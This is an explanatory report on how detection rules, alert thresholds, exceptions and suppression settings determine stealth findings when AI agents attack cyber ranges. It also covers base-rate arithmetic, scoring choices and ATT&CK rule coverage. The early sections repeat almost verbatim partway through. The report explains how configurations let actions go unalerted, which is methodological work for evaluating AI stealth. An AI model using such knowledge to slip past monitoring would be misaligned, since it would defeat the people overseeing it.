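# How detection rules and their tuning shape findings about AI stealth

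## How detection rules turn an attacker's actions into alerts

Organisations look for intruders on their computer networks by recording events and checking them against detection rules. The recorded events, called telemetry, include programs starting, users logging in and machines opening network connections. A detection rule is a written condition that produces an alert when recorded events match it. Security teams get most of what they learn about an attack from these alerts, because there is too much telemetry for them to read.

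Researchers also use detection rules to assess AI systems. They let an AI agent (a language model that runs commands on its own) attack a cyber range (a simulated network for attack and defence tests) and check which of its actions raise alerts. A stealth result is a finding about how far an attacker's actions went without raising alerts.

The number of alerts depends on the detection content as well as on the attacker. Detection content is the rule set (the collection of rules that is switched on) together with its thresholds, exceptions and suppression settings, each discussed below. The same recorded attack can produce several alerts under one configuration and none under another. If a report gives only the alert count, readers can't tell whether a low count is due to the agent's stealth or to a configuration that raises few alerts.

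### Where the rules run

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and may block what it detects. Security information and event management (SIEM) is a central system that collects logs from many machines and runs rules over them. An intrusion detection system (IDS) raises alerts on suspicious network or host activity. The US standards agency NIST (2007) groups IDSs with intrusion prevention systems, which can also block activity, as tools to identify and stop harmful incidents.

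The boundaries between these systems are loose. Elastic's *Rule Fields*, part of the documentation for a widely used log-search system, adds firewalls and web filters to the list of products whose rules generate alerts. SIEM rules also often run over data that an EDR agent collected. A single action can therefore be checked against several rule sets, each with its own settings, and a report that mentions only "an EDR" may omit the system that held most of the rules.

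Blocking complicates measurement because if a product stops an attack at its second step, the later steps never happen and can't be measured. Assessors can avoid this by using detection-only mode, in which a product raises alerts but does not block. Aurora, an EDR agent from the German firm Nextron, does something close to this by default. According to ASGARD's *Sigma*, a chapter in the manual for the console that manages Aurora, the agent only simulates its responses, logging what it would have done, unless an administrator activates them.

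### One command, from event to alert

Suppose an attacker gets into a Windows computer and types `whoami`, a built-in command that prints the name of the current account. Intruders run it to find out what privileges they have, but administrators and many scripts run it too.

First, something has to record the event. *Detection Engineering* (2024), from the makers of the open-source investigation tool Velociraptor, explains that Windows can log the start of a program in its Security Log as event 4688, and that an EDR agent can keep its own record. Some rules need a kind of logging that an administrator must first turn on, and the rule format has a free-text field for saying so. The record also has to reach the place where the rules run. APNIC's *Sigma* (2021) notes that organisations may send only certain logs to the SIEM, for technical or licensing reasons, and put the rest in a bulk store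 with a different query language. The SIEM's rules do not check the events in that store.

Then a rule has to match. Sigma is an open format for writing rules over log events, and SigmaHQ, the project behind it, maintains a public repository of more than 3,000 rules that users can convert into the query languages of many commercial products. One of the shortest comes from Roth (2018), in *Whoami Utility Execution*. Without its references, tags and identifiers, and with its list of false positives shortened, it reads:

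```
title: Whoami Utility Execution
status: test
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    selection:
        - Image|endswith: '\whoami.exe'
        - OriginalFileName: 'whoami.exe'
    condition: selection
falsepositives:
    - Admin activity
    - Monitoring activity
level: low
```

An analyst sees the title. The status `test` means the rule is mostly stable but may need small adjustments for a particular network. The `logsource` lines restrict the rule to program starts on Windows.

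The `selection` block lists two alternatives, and matching either is enough. `Image` is the full path of the program that started, and `endswith` compares only the end of that path, so the folder doesn't matter. `OriginalFileName` is the name stored inside the program file, which stays the same if somebody renames the file. The `condition` line makes the rule fire whenever the selection matches. Longer rules join several selections with "and", "or" and "not". The entries under `falsepositives` are notes for human readers about false alarms, which are alerts raised by harmless activity, and don't affect matching. The last line gives the severity, the rank the rule gives its alerts.

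Even a rule this simple leaves decisions to whoever installs it. As Velociraptor points out, `logsource` does not specify which event log supplies the data, and field names differ between systems: Sigma's `CommandLine` is `process.command_line` in Elastic's schema. If the translation is wrong, an enabled rule may never fire. According to *Rules*, part of the documentation for the open-source monitoring platform Wazuh, its detection engine rejects any rule that refers to a field missing from its schema. Other systems may not check this, so a list of enabled rules is weaker evidence than a demonstration that each one fires on a known event.

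The rule must also be enabled, and the default varies by vendor. Fortinet's *FortiSIEM Rules* includes an adapted copy of Roth's rule that is enabled by default. Graylog's *windows trukno sigma rules content pack*, a bundle of 77 Sigma rules for another SIEM, leaves every new rule disabled until the customer selects which to enable. If an assessor installs a bundle like that and doesn't open the rules page, none of its rules will run.

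Once a rule matches, its severity level indicates how to respond. Sigma has five levels, defined in the comments of Docs.rs' *rule.rs*, source code for a library that implements version 2.0.0 of the Sigma specification. Informational matches should not trigger an alert. Low matches are notable but rarely incidents, and become relevant in large numbers or in combination. Analysts should manually review medium matches fairly often and high matches promptly. Critical is for cases close to certainty, which analysts should review immediately.

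A rule's author sets its severity in advance, based on a guess about how often matches will turn out to be attacks. The severity does not measure what the action achieved for a particular attacker, and it varies between vendors and releases. Fortinet gives its copy of the whoami rule a numerical severity of 5, while Elastic ranks its own rule for the same command as low, with a risk score of 21. SigmaHQ's *Releases* (2024) records that in April 2024 the project lowered the severity of a rule about the Windows kernel debugger to medium. The same event would have counted as at least high under the previous release.

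An alert threshold is the severity, score or event count below which nothing is shown to the security team or counted by the assessor. The default can differ even between related systems. Wazuh's *Alert threshold* sets the minimum level for logging an alert at 3, while the minimum in OSSEC, the older project from which Wazuh grew, is 1. A level-2 match therefore produces an alert in OSSEC but not in Wazuh. OSSEC also has a separate threshold for sending e-mail, set at 7 by default. A level-5 alert is logged but not e-mailed, so the team sees it only if someone opens the log file.

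The choice of rule package can also act as a threshold. The default SigmaHQ package includes only rules rated high or critical, so it omits the whoami rule.

An exception is a condition added to a rule to prevent known harmless matches by excluding named users, hosts or programs. If a monitoring account runs `whoami` every hour, an administrator can define a filter for that account and change the last part of the rule to `selection and not filter`, which Wazuh describes as the standard way to reduce false positives. The engine checks the exception before it creates an alert, so an excluded event usually leaves no record that it would otherwise have matched. Filters that an administrator adds in ASGARD apply on top of the rule's own logic and survive automatic updates, so two networks with the same version of a rule may behave differently because an administrator added a filter on one of them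 years ago.

Suppression hides, merges or delays alerts after a rule has matched. Elastic's whoami rule, which runs every five minutes, does this crudely by producing at most 100 alerts per run. If harmless scripts on a network fill that quota, an attacker's command could match the rule without producing an alert.

The remaining alerts appear on a screen or in an inbox, and the assessor then has to decide how to count them. *Whoami.EXE Execution From Privileged Process* (Roth and Kheirkhabarov, 2022) is a second rule for the same command that applies when privileged accounts run it, so one command from such an account can raise two alerts. The assessor would record two detections if counting alerts, but only one if counting actions that raised any alert. Both methods are defensible, but their results are not comparable.

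### Four ways for an action to go unnoticed

When a report describes an action as "undetected", it could mean any of four things, and they support quite different conclusions about the attacker.

The action may have gone unrecorded because no sensor covered that machine or that kind of activity, or because the relevant logging was off. In that case the rules are irrelevant, and no later analysis of the telemetry can recover the event. Without knowing what the sensors covered, it is hard to tell whether the attacker was careful or just happened to act where nothing was being recorded.

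The action may have been recorded in the telemetry without matching any active rule. This outcome is closest to what people usually mean by stealth, but how much it shows depends on the breadth of the rule set. It is informative if the action evaded thousands of well-tested rules, but not if it evaded only 20, particularly if none of them concerned the technique.

A third possibility is that the action was matched but silenced, meaning that a rule described it but a threshold, an exception or a suppression setting prevented the alert. I would count events covered by an exception here, even though the engine technically reports no match, because the rule as originally written would have fired.

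## How detection rules turn an attacker's actions into alerts

Organisations look for intruders on their computer networks by recording events, such as programs starting, users logging in and machines opening network connections, and checking these records, called telemetry, against detection rules. A detection rule is a written condition that produces an alert when recorded events match it. The alert goes to a security team. The team cannot read all the telemetry, so most of what it learns about an attack comes from these alerts.

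Researchers who assess AI systems use the same detection rules to measure stealth. They let an AI agent, a language model that runs commands on its own, attack a simulated network called a cyber range, then check which of its actions raise alerts. A stealth result is a finding about how far an attacker's actions went without raising alerts.

The number of alerts depends on the attacker and on the detection content, which is the rule set (the rules that are switched on) together with its thresholds, exceptions and suppression settings. The same recorded attack can produce a string of alerts under one configuration and none under another. If a report gives only the alert count, readers cannot tell whether a low count is due to a stealthy agent or to a configuration that produces few alerts.

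### Where the rules run

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and may block what it finds. Security information and event management (SIEM) is a central system that collects logs from many machines and runs rules over them. An intrusion detection system (IDS) raises alerts on suspicious network or host activity. The US standards agency NIST (2007) groups IDSs with related systems that block such activity, as tools to identify and stop harmful incidents.

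The boundaries between detection products are loose. Elastic's *Rule Fields*, part of the documentation for a widely used log-search system, also lists firewalls and web filters among the products whose rules generate alerts. Elastic's *Whoami Process Activity*, a SIEM rule for a common Windows command, runs on data from the company's EDR agent and from other vendors' products. Several rule sets, each with its own settings, can therefore apply to a single action, and a report that mentions only "an EDR" may omit the system that held most of the rules.

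If a product blocks an attack at step two, assessors cannot measure how it would have handled the later steps. They can avoid this by using detection-only mode, in which the product raises alerts but does not block. Aurora, an EDR agent from Nextron, works in a similar way by default. According to the *Sigma* chapter of the manual for ASGARD, the console that manages Aurora, the agent generally only simulates its responses unless an administrator activates them, and logs what it would have done.

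### One command, from event to alert

Suppose an attacker has got into a Windows computer and types `whoami`, a built-in command that prints the name of the current account. Intruders run it to find out what privileges they have. Administrators and many scripts run it too.

First, something has to record the event. *Detection Engineering* (2024), from the makers of the open-source investigation tool Velociraptor, explains that Windows can log the start of a program to its Security Log as event 4688, and that an EDR agent can keep its own record. Some rules need a kind of logging that an administrator must first turn on. The record also has to reach the system that runs the rules. APNIC's *Sigma* (2021) notes that organisations may send only certain logs to the SIEM, for technical or licensing reasons, and put the rest in a bulk store with a different query language. The SIEM's rules don't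 check events in that store.

Then a rule has to match. Sigma is an open format for writing rules over log events, and SigmaHQ, the project behind it, maintains a public repository of more than 3,000 rules that users can convert into the query languages of many commercial products. One of the shortest comes from Roth (2018), in *Whoami Utility Execution*. Without its references, tags and identifiers, and with a shorter list of false positives, it reads:

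```
title: Whoami Utility Execution
status: test
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    selection:
        - Image|endswith: '\whoami.exe'
        - OriginalFileName: 'whoami.exe'
    condition: selection
falsepositives:
    - Admin activity
    - Monitoring activity
level: low
```

An analyst sees the title. The status `test` means the rule is mostly stable but may need small adjustments for a particular network. The `logsource` lines limit the rule to program starts on Windows.

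The `selection` section lists two alternatives, and matching either is enough. `Image` is the full path of the program that started, and `endswith` compares only the end of that path, so the folder doesn't matter. `OriginalFileName` is the name stored inside the program file, which stays the same if somebody renames the file. The `condition` line makes the rule fire whenever the selection matches; longer rules join several selections with "and", "or" and "not". The entries under `falsepositives` don't affect matching. They list likely false alarms, which are alerts raised by harmless activity, for human readers. The last line gives the severity, the rank that a rule assigns to its alerts.

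Even with a rule this simple, whoever installs it has to make some decisions. According to Velociraptor, `logsource` does not specify which event log supplies the data, and field names differ between systems. Sigma's `CommandLine`, for example, is `process.command_line` in Elastic's schema. If the translation is wrong, the rule can be enabled and still never fire. *Rules*, from the documentation of the open-source monitoring platform Wazuh, describes a detection engine that guards against this by rejecting any rule that refers to a field missing from its schema. Other systems may have no such check, so a list of enabled rules is weaker evidence than a demonstration that each one fires on a known event.

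The rule must also be turned on, and default settings differ between vendors. Fortinet's *FortiSIEM Rules* includes an adapted copy of Roth's rule that is active by default. Graylog's *windows trukno sigma rules content pack* contains 77 Sigma rules for another SIEM, all of which are off until the customer enables them. An assessor who installs the pack without enabling any rules will get no alerts from it.

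Sigma has five severity levels for rule matches. The comments in *rule.rs* on Docs.rs, source code for a library that implements version 2.0.0 of the Sigma specification, define the levels largely by the response they call for. Informational matches should not trigger alerts. Low matches are notable but rarely incidents, and become relevant in large numbers or in combination. Analysts should manually review medium matches fairly often and review high matches promptly. The critical level is for near-certain cases, which analysts should look at immediately.

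A rule's author sets its severity in advance, so the severity doesn't measure what the action achieved for a particular attacker. It isn't stable either. Fortinet gives its copy of the whoami rule a numerical severity of 5, while Elastic ranks its own rule for the same command as low, with a risk score of 21. Severities also change between releases. SigmaHQ's *Releases* (2024) records that the project reduced a rule about the Windows kernel debugger to medium in April 2024. The same event would have counted as high or critical under the previous release.

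An alert threshold is the severity, score or event count below which the security team sees nothing or the assessor counts nothing. Defaults can differ even between related tools. Wazuh's *Alert threshold* gives level 3 as the default minimum for logging an alert. In OSSEC, the older project from which Wazuh grew, the minimum is 1, so a level-2 match produces an alert in OSSEC but not in Wazuh. OSSEC has a separate threshold for sending e-mail, which is 7 by default. A level-5 alert is therefore logged but not e-mailed, and the team sees it only if somebody opens the log file. Choosing a package of rules can have the same effect as a threshold. The default package from SigmaHQ holds only high and critical rules, so it does not contain the whoami rule.

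An exception is a condition added to a rule so that known harmless activity by named users, hosts or programs no longer triggers it. If a monitoring account runs `whoami` every hour, an administrator can define a filter for that account and change the rule's condition to `selection and not filter`, which Wazuh describes as the standard pattern for reducing false positives. The engine checks the exception during matching, before any alert exists, so an excepted event may leave no trace that it would otherwise have matched. Filters that an administrator adds in ASGARD apply on top of the rule's own logic and survive automatic updates, so the same version of a rule may behave differently on two networks because of a filter someone added years ago.

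Suppression hides, merges or delays alerts after a rule has matched. Elastic's whoami rule runs every five minutes and produces at most 100 alerts per run, which is a crude form of suppression.

The alerts that remain after these steps appear on a screen or in an inbox, and the assessor must decide how to count them. Roth and Kheirkhabarov (2022), in *Whoami.EXE Execution From Privileged Process*, published another rule for the whoami command that applies when privileged accounts run it, so one command from such an account can raise two alerts. The assessor would then get two by counting alerts, but one by counting actions that raised any alert. Both methods are defensible, but their totals are not directly comparable.

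### Four ways for an action to go unnoticed

When a report describes an action as "undetected", it could mean any of four things, and they support quite different conclusions about the attacker.

The network may not have recorded the action, either because no sensor covered that machine or that kind of activity, or because the relevant logging was off. The rules then make no difference, and no later analysis of the telemetry can recover the event. Without knowing what the sensors covered, it is hard to say whether the attacker was careful or lucky.

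An action can also be recorded in the telemetry but match no active rule. This is probably closest to what people usually mean by stealth, but how much it shows depends on the breadth of the rule set. Evading thousands of well-tested rules is informative in a way that evading 20 is not, particularly if none of the 20 concerned the technique.

Other actions are matched but silenced. A rule described the action, but a threshold, an exception or a suppression setting kept the alert from appearing. Excepted events belong in this group even though the engine records no match, because the rule as originally written would have fired. A silenced match is mostly evidence about the configuration, since the attacker did something that a rule author had already thought of.

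Finally, an action can trigger an alert that the security team ignores, perhaps because there are hundreds of others. This outcome depends on the team and its workload, so an experiment without defenders cannot measure it.

Replay can often separate these cases after an attack has finished. It runs the stored telemetry through another rule set, or through the same one with different settings. Nobody has to respond to the results in real time, so the rules can be far more sensitive. Velociraptor's *Triaging Logs* recommends the approach partly because it allows "very noisy signatures". LimaCharlie, a security platform, offers a scan of stored logs in which the user picks the minimum severity, with informational as the default. If an action appears in such a scan but did not appear live, the telemetry was there and something in the detection content kept it from appearing live. If no scan finds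 an action, the raw events have to be checked to see whether the network recorded it at all.

### An invented run of ten actions

The following example and its numbers are invented. An agent carries out ten actions on a cyber range. Seven each match one rule, with one match rated critical, two high, two medium and two low. The network records two of the other three actions, but they match no rule. It does not record the last one. The assessor then scores the same stored telemetry under three settings.

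| Setting | Not recorded | Recorded but unmatched | Matched but silenced | Alerts counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rule on, all severities counted | 1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Every rule on, only high and critical counted | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Only high and critical counted, critical rule off, exception for an administration tool | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Counting only high and critical alerts removes the two medium and two low ones, which leaves three. In the last row, the critical rule is also off, so the action it used to catch no longer matches any rule. Both high alerts involved the same administration tool, and a single exception for that tool removes them, leaving no alerts.

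A report could accurately say of the last row that the agent completed ten actions without raising an alert, but the same actions raised seven alerts in the first row. If the assessor kept the exception and left the critical rule off but counted alerts of every severity, there would be four. A reader who knew about the exception and the missing rule but not the severity threshold would therefore still be badly misled.

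All of these settings are plausible. The ASGARD manual advises customers not to enable low rules and to add medium ones one at a time, after testing, so the middle row seems closer to ordinary practice than the first. It is also understandable to add an exception for a tool that administrators use all day if it causes false alarms every day.

Each row is an operating point, which is one setting of the detection content together with the detection rate and false-alarm rate it gives. The detection rates are 70%, 30% and 0% of actions. The false-alarm rates are unknown because the invented run contains no harmless activity. Measuring them requires a benign baseline, which is ordinary activity that the assessor has recorded or simulated. Without one, the assessor can't tell whether a security team could tolerate the false alarms from the 70% setting.

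## The arithmetic of thresholds, exceptions and false alarms

Security teams don't switch on every rule or read alerts of every severity, although doing so could catch more attacks. Harmless events outnumber attack events so heavily that even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real alerts. The settings teams choose instead miss some attacks, and a stealth result measured under those settings includes those misses.

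### Why most alerts can be false

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to computer networks. Let b be the base rate, the share of all events that belong to an attack. Let d be the detection rate, the share of attack events that raise an alert, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that raise one. Then:

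```
P(attack | alert) = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)
```

The numerator counts attack events with an alert. The denominator adds the harmless events with an alert.

Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two attacks a day leave ten records each, so 20 records in a million belong to an attack. Suppose detection is perfect. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the harmless records raise about ten alerts a day against 20 real ones, so about two alerts in three are real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000 they raise about 1,000, and only one alert in fifty is real. (Axelsson groups the records into events of ten, which gives two real alerts a day against one or 100 false ones. The proportions are the same.)

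One person could probably get through 102 alerts a day, but Axelsson worried that the person would stop taking them seriously. He assumed this would happen once about half were false. Nobody had run experiments on this for intrusion detection. He based the assumption on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even sooner.

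The detection rate affects this result much less than the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the share of alerts that are real falls only from 67% to 58% if the rules catch just 70% of attack events. A team that wants alerts it can trust therefore gains far more by cutting false alarms than by catching more attacks, but most ways of cutting false alarms also make the rules less likely to flag attackers.

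More recent figures look worse than Axelsson's. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly two to thirteen a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that led to no compromise, and 49% came from rules that correctly matched activity with a legitimate business reason.

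Some authors use "false-positive rate" for f, and others use it for the share of alerts that are false. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a hacking competition that penalised teams for raising alerts, uses it in the second sense. The two numbers can differ greatly. On Axelsson's network, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that 98% of alerts are false.

The team can learn very little from an absence of alerts. On Axelsson's network, 99.998% of records are harmless, so a monitor that never raised an alert would still be right about 99.998% of them. An assessor, however, knows that an attack took place, and can learn something about the detection rate if no alert was raised during it.

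A cyber range can also hide the false alarms that a noisy rule set would raise on a real network. If the range has no simulated users or background traffic, b is close to 1, and almost every alert is real whatever the value of f. The assessor can then run every rule at full sensitivity and see no drawback.

### What an exception buys and what it costs

If one backup program caused 95 of the 100 daily false alarms in Axelsson's noisier case (the 95 is an invented figure), an exception for that program would leave five false alarms and two real alerts a day. Real alerts would rise from 2% to 29% of the total.

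The alternatives are less appealing. As Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out, the person maintaining a rule can rarely remove the harmless program from the network. Rewriting the rule takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible, because the record may hold nothing that distinguishes harmless activity from malicious activity. Deleting the rule gives up its coverage. Lowering the severity seems more useful than they allow. They dismiss it because the number of alerts stays the same, but Elastic's *Tuning prebuilt detection rules* recommends lower risk scores for authorised activity to keep the detection while taking it out of high-priority queues. An assessor who counts only high-severity alerts will then miss those matches too.

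The 29% figure holds only if no attacker does anything the exception covers. If one of the two daily attacks ran through the backup program, the team would see one real alert and five false ones. The share of real alerts would be 17%, still eight times better than before. The exception would look like a success by the measure the team can see, even though the rule would miss half of the attacks.

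### Detection rate against false-alarm rate

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at many operating points. It runs from the corner where nothing raises an alert and both rates are 0 to the corner where everything does and both are 1. Loosening a rule usually raises both rates. A detector that raises alerts at random falls on the straight line between those corners, so any useful detector falls above it.

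Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give five operating points for a detector modelled on one from a 1998 evaluation that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored. The simulated network in that evaluation had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions in a day. Multiplying their rates by those counts gives:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Intrusions caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real |
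|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100,000 | 60% | 26 | 13 | 66% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 66% | 28 | 33 | 46% |
| 7 in 100,000 | 68% | 29 | 46 | 39% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 70% | 30 | 66 | 31% |
| 15 in 100,000 | 72% | 31 | 99 | 24% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom one catches about five more intrusions a day and adds 86 false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney choose between settings by expected cost. If missing an intrusion costs C times as much as responding to a false alarm, and the team responds to every alert, the expected cost per session, in units of one false alarm, is:

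```
(1 − b) × f + C × b × (1 − d)
```

Under the formula, the bottom row is best when C is 500 and the top row is best when C is 5. Two competent teams with the same product could therefore choose opposite ends of the table if they have different amounts to lose.

Some researchers summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ulvila and Gaffney reject this because the area ignores the costs and the base rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of AI agents under an attacker's control that had an area of 0.879. But when 2% of the runs were attacks, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one.

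The share of that detector's alerts that were real also depended on which harmless runs were used for comparison. It was about 12% with only ordinary harmless runs and about 4% with only "hard negatives", the cases most easily mistaken for attacks. Similarly, a rule set will look better when tested against a benign baseline of people reading e-mail than against one that includes administrators at work.

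The curve separates the effect of tuning from the effect of attacker skill. Tightening the rules moves the operating point down the curve. A stealthier attacker lowers the curve itself, because the rules catch fewer of its actions at each false-alarm rate. The 60% and 72% in the table come from the same detector facing the same attacks, but a reader who saw only those figures could easily attribute them to two attackers of different skill.

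Comparing two agents properly requires a curve for each, measured against the same harmless activity. If the curves cross, neither agent is stealthier at every setting.

### How a threshold can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents complete the same task. Agent A sets off six low-severity alerts, and Agent B sets off one high-severity and one low-severity alert. If the assessor counts every alert, B is quieter, with two alerts to A's six. If the assessor counts only high-severity alerts, A is quieter, with none to B's one, even though the recorded actions and the rules are the same.

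Weighting alerts by severity avoids the sharp cut-off but doesn't settle the order. Kern and colleagues gave each team in their competition a penalty:

```
P = sum, over all detection systems and severities, of (weight × number of alerts)
```

They set separate weights for each system because severity labels differ in meaning. Low alerts from Wazuh often had nothing to do with a compromise, while low alerts from a commercial EDR product often did. Wazuh's weights for critical, high, medium and low alerts were 50, 3, 1 and 0.05. For Suricata, an open-source network IDS, they were 500, 30, 20 and 10. Here is how the two invented agents would score if all their alerts came from one system:

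| Scoring method | Agent A | Agent B | Quieter agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert counts as 1 | 6 | 2 | B |
| Only high alerts count | 0 | 1 | A |
| Wazuh weights | 0.3 | 3.05 | A |
| Suricata weights | 60 | 40 | B |

The order flips when one high alert is worth exactly five low ones. The ratio is 60 under Wazuh's weights and 3 under Suricata's, so the two produce opposite orders. Both ratios may be sensible for their own products, but in a case like this one, the assessor's choice of ratio determines which result ranks first.

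### The chance that a whole run raises no alert

Some scores treat a run as stealthy only if it raises no alert at all. Suppose each action raises an alert with probability p, whatever happened with the other actions. One action stays silent with probability 1 − p, two actions both stay silent with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and a run of n actions stays silent with probability (1 − p)^n. For a run of 20 actions:

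| Chance of an alert per action (p) | Chance of a silent run | Average number of alerting actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 36% | 1 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 |

A modest change in the detection rules, such as counting low-severity alerts as well as high-severity ones, could plausibly raise p, the chance that an action raises an alert, from 1% to 10%. The agent would then go from usually finishing without an alert to rarely doing so. The number of actions also matters. If p is 5%, a run of 10 actions has a 60% chance of raising no alerts, while a run of 40 has a 13% chance. An agent that needs fewer steps will therefore look stealthier even if each step is just as likely to be detected.

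The formula assumes independence, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption. An ordinary detection rule gives the same result every time it checks the same record. The randomness in p comes from which actions the agent chooses and how the network is set up, and both affect many actions at once.

Suppose an agent does all its work through one administration tool. On 90% of networks an exception covers the tool, and none of the agent's 20 actions raises an alert. On the other 10% every action raises one. The average chance that an action raises an alert is still 10%, and the average run still has two actions that do. But 90% of runs raise no alerts, compared with the 12% that the formula gives.

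Real products make it easy for one exception to silence many rules. Elastic's *Create and manage shared exception lists* describes lists that administrators can link to many rules, so a single entry for a trusted program can silence all of them whenever that program is involved. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that Sigma gained a similar feature in August 2024, with filters that apply one exclusion across many rules.

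Rules that count events break independence in another way. Bitdefender's documentation for its log platform gives the example of a rule that triggers on ten failed logins from the same address. The first nine attempts raise no alert, and the tenth raises one only because of the nine before it. An assessor could record that as one alerted action out of ten or as ten out of ten.

The formula can also overestimate the share of silent runs. If 19 of the 20 actions never raise an alert and the remaining one always does, the average chance of an alert per action is 5%, and the formula gives 36% silent runs when the true figure is zero. A realistic attack may well include a step that the agent cannot avoid and the rules reliably catch.

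Adding a second detection product doesn't necessarily catch the attacks that the first misses. Ulvila and Gaffney calculate that two independent detectors, one catching 72% of intrusions and the other 50%, together catch 86%, since both miss only 14% (28% × 50%). But if an administrator has exempted the same tool in both products, the second adds nothing against attacks that run through that tool.

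### Choosing a stealth score

The alert count is the easiest score to collect and probably the worst for comparing studies, because it can change even when the rules catch the same actions. Overlapping rules raise it, suppression lowers it, and one rule that fires often can supply most of the total.

The share of actions that trigger an alert removes most of that distortion, because each action counts once however many rules it triggers. Kern and colleagues use a version of this measure, the share of attack steps in the teams' write-ups that triggered at least one alert. The share still depends on the breadth of the rule set, the severity threshold and the exceptions, and it ranged from 70% to 0% in the invented ten-action run. It also depends on what the assessor counts as an action, since a script that runs ten commands could be one action or ten.

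Scoring a run by whether it raised any alert makes the result depend heavily on the most sensitive rule in the set. Switching on one low-severity rule for a common command can turn nearly every run from a pass into a fail. False alarms can also make a run fail, unless the assessor traces each alert to its cause. On Axelsson's network, with 100,000 events a day and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, only about 37% of days would pass without a false alarm, so an attacker who did nothing all day would fail more often than not.

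Time to first alert is closest to what a defender cares about, since an early warning leaves time to respond. It depends most on the settings for early activity, such as looking around the network, where rules often have low severity, and on any delay between the event and the alert. Runs that raise no alert have no time to record, and if they are dropped, the average covers only runs in which the agent was caught. The unit also matters, because a fast agent may finish its whole attack during a delay in which a human attacker would complete only a few steps. Kern and colleagues did not measure time to detection, because it would have required logging software on the competitors' machines, which they feared would discourage people from taking part.

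*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) judges runs without detection rules. Three language models read the full record of each agent's run. Their majority verdict decides whether the run passed, and the average of their scores, from 0 to 1, gives a graded result. Exceptions and alert thresholds can't affect these verdicts, but the method's own rules can. For example, a judge's reply that doesn't fit the required format counts as a failure with a score of 0. The judges also consider matters such as leaked passwords and destructive changes, so a run could fail without doing anything that a monitoring system would have flagged.

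## What published rule sets cover and how they differ

Every score based on alerts depends on what the rules are written to detect. Some vendors publish their rules, so researchers can check this by reading them, without running an attack.

Most of these comparisons use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE compiles from real incidents. It sorts behaviour into tactics, the attacker's aims, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. Credential Access is a tactic, for example, and copying stored passwords out of the operating system is a technique under it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. A procedure is what an attacker did on a particular machine, and one technique can be carried out through many procedures. Rule authors tag their rules with the techniques they mean to detect, so anyone who has the rules can count how many techniques they cover.

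### About half of the catalogue

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, measured ATT&CK coverage for three commercial products: the EDR product Carbon Black and the SIEMs Splunk and Elastic. They copied each rule set in October 2022 and removed rules that had no technique tag or that the vendor had marked as deprecated or unfinished. They counted a technique as covered if at least one remaining rule carried its tag, then divided the number of covered techniques by the 191 in version 11 of ATT&CK. They left out sub-techniques because the vendors rarely tagged them. They analysed Sigma separately because its rules come from hundreds of contributors and may not all go through the same quality checks.

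| Rule set, October 2022 | Tagged rules | Techniques covered | Share of 191 | Medium rules and above only | High rules and above only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 43% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 42% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 74% | 62% |

Carbon Black had nearly twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only 13 more techniques. Extra rules often go to techniques that already have some. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run code through trusted system programs.

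The products had similar priorities. Virkud and colleagues ranked the techniques by their share of each rule set and found correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 between the rankings, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relationship. The products differed more in which techniques they had no rules for. All three had rules for 11 of the 13 techniques for gaining higher privileges. For exfiltration, getting stolen data out of the network, all three had rules for only one of nine techniques, and five had no rule in any product. For Impact, the tactic that includes destroying data, 12 of 13 techniques had a rule in at least one product, but only one had a rule in all three. The task an assessor sets can therefore affect a stealth result as much as the agent does. An agent that has to gain administrator rights will face relevant rules in any of these products, while one that has to damage a system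 may face them in only some.

No commercial product had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of those techniques to work out why, sometimes giving more than one reason. For 21 techniques, the known detection methods were ineffective, in many cases because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen targeted infrastructure that endpoint software doesn't monitor, and nine depended on which applications a customer uses. The researchers could not explain why two had no rules. Full coverage therefore isn't a sensible goal for an endpoint product, and a vendor with 55% coverage hasn't necessarily neglected the rest.

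### What the severity labels remove

The last two columns of the table matter more for stealth results than the headline percentages. Virkud and colleagues used a standard scale for software flaws to convert the vendors' numerical scores to low, medium, high and critical, then recounted coverage without the lower-ranked rules. With only high and critical rules, coverage fell by about half in Splunk and Elastic but by only a sixth in Carbon Black. An assessor who counts only high-severity alerts on every product therefore excludes far more of the coverage in Splunk and Elastic than in Carbon Black.

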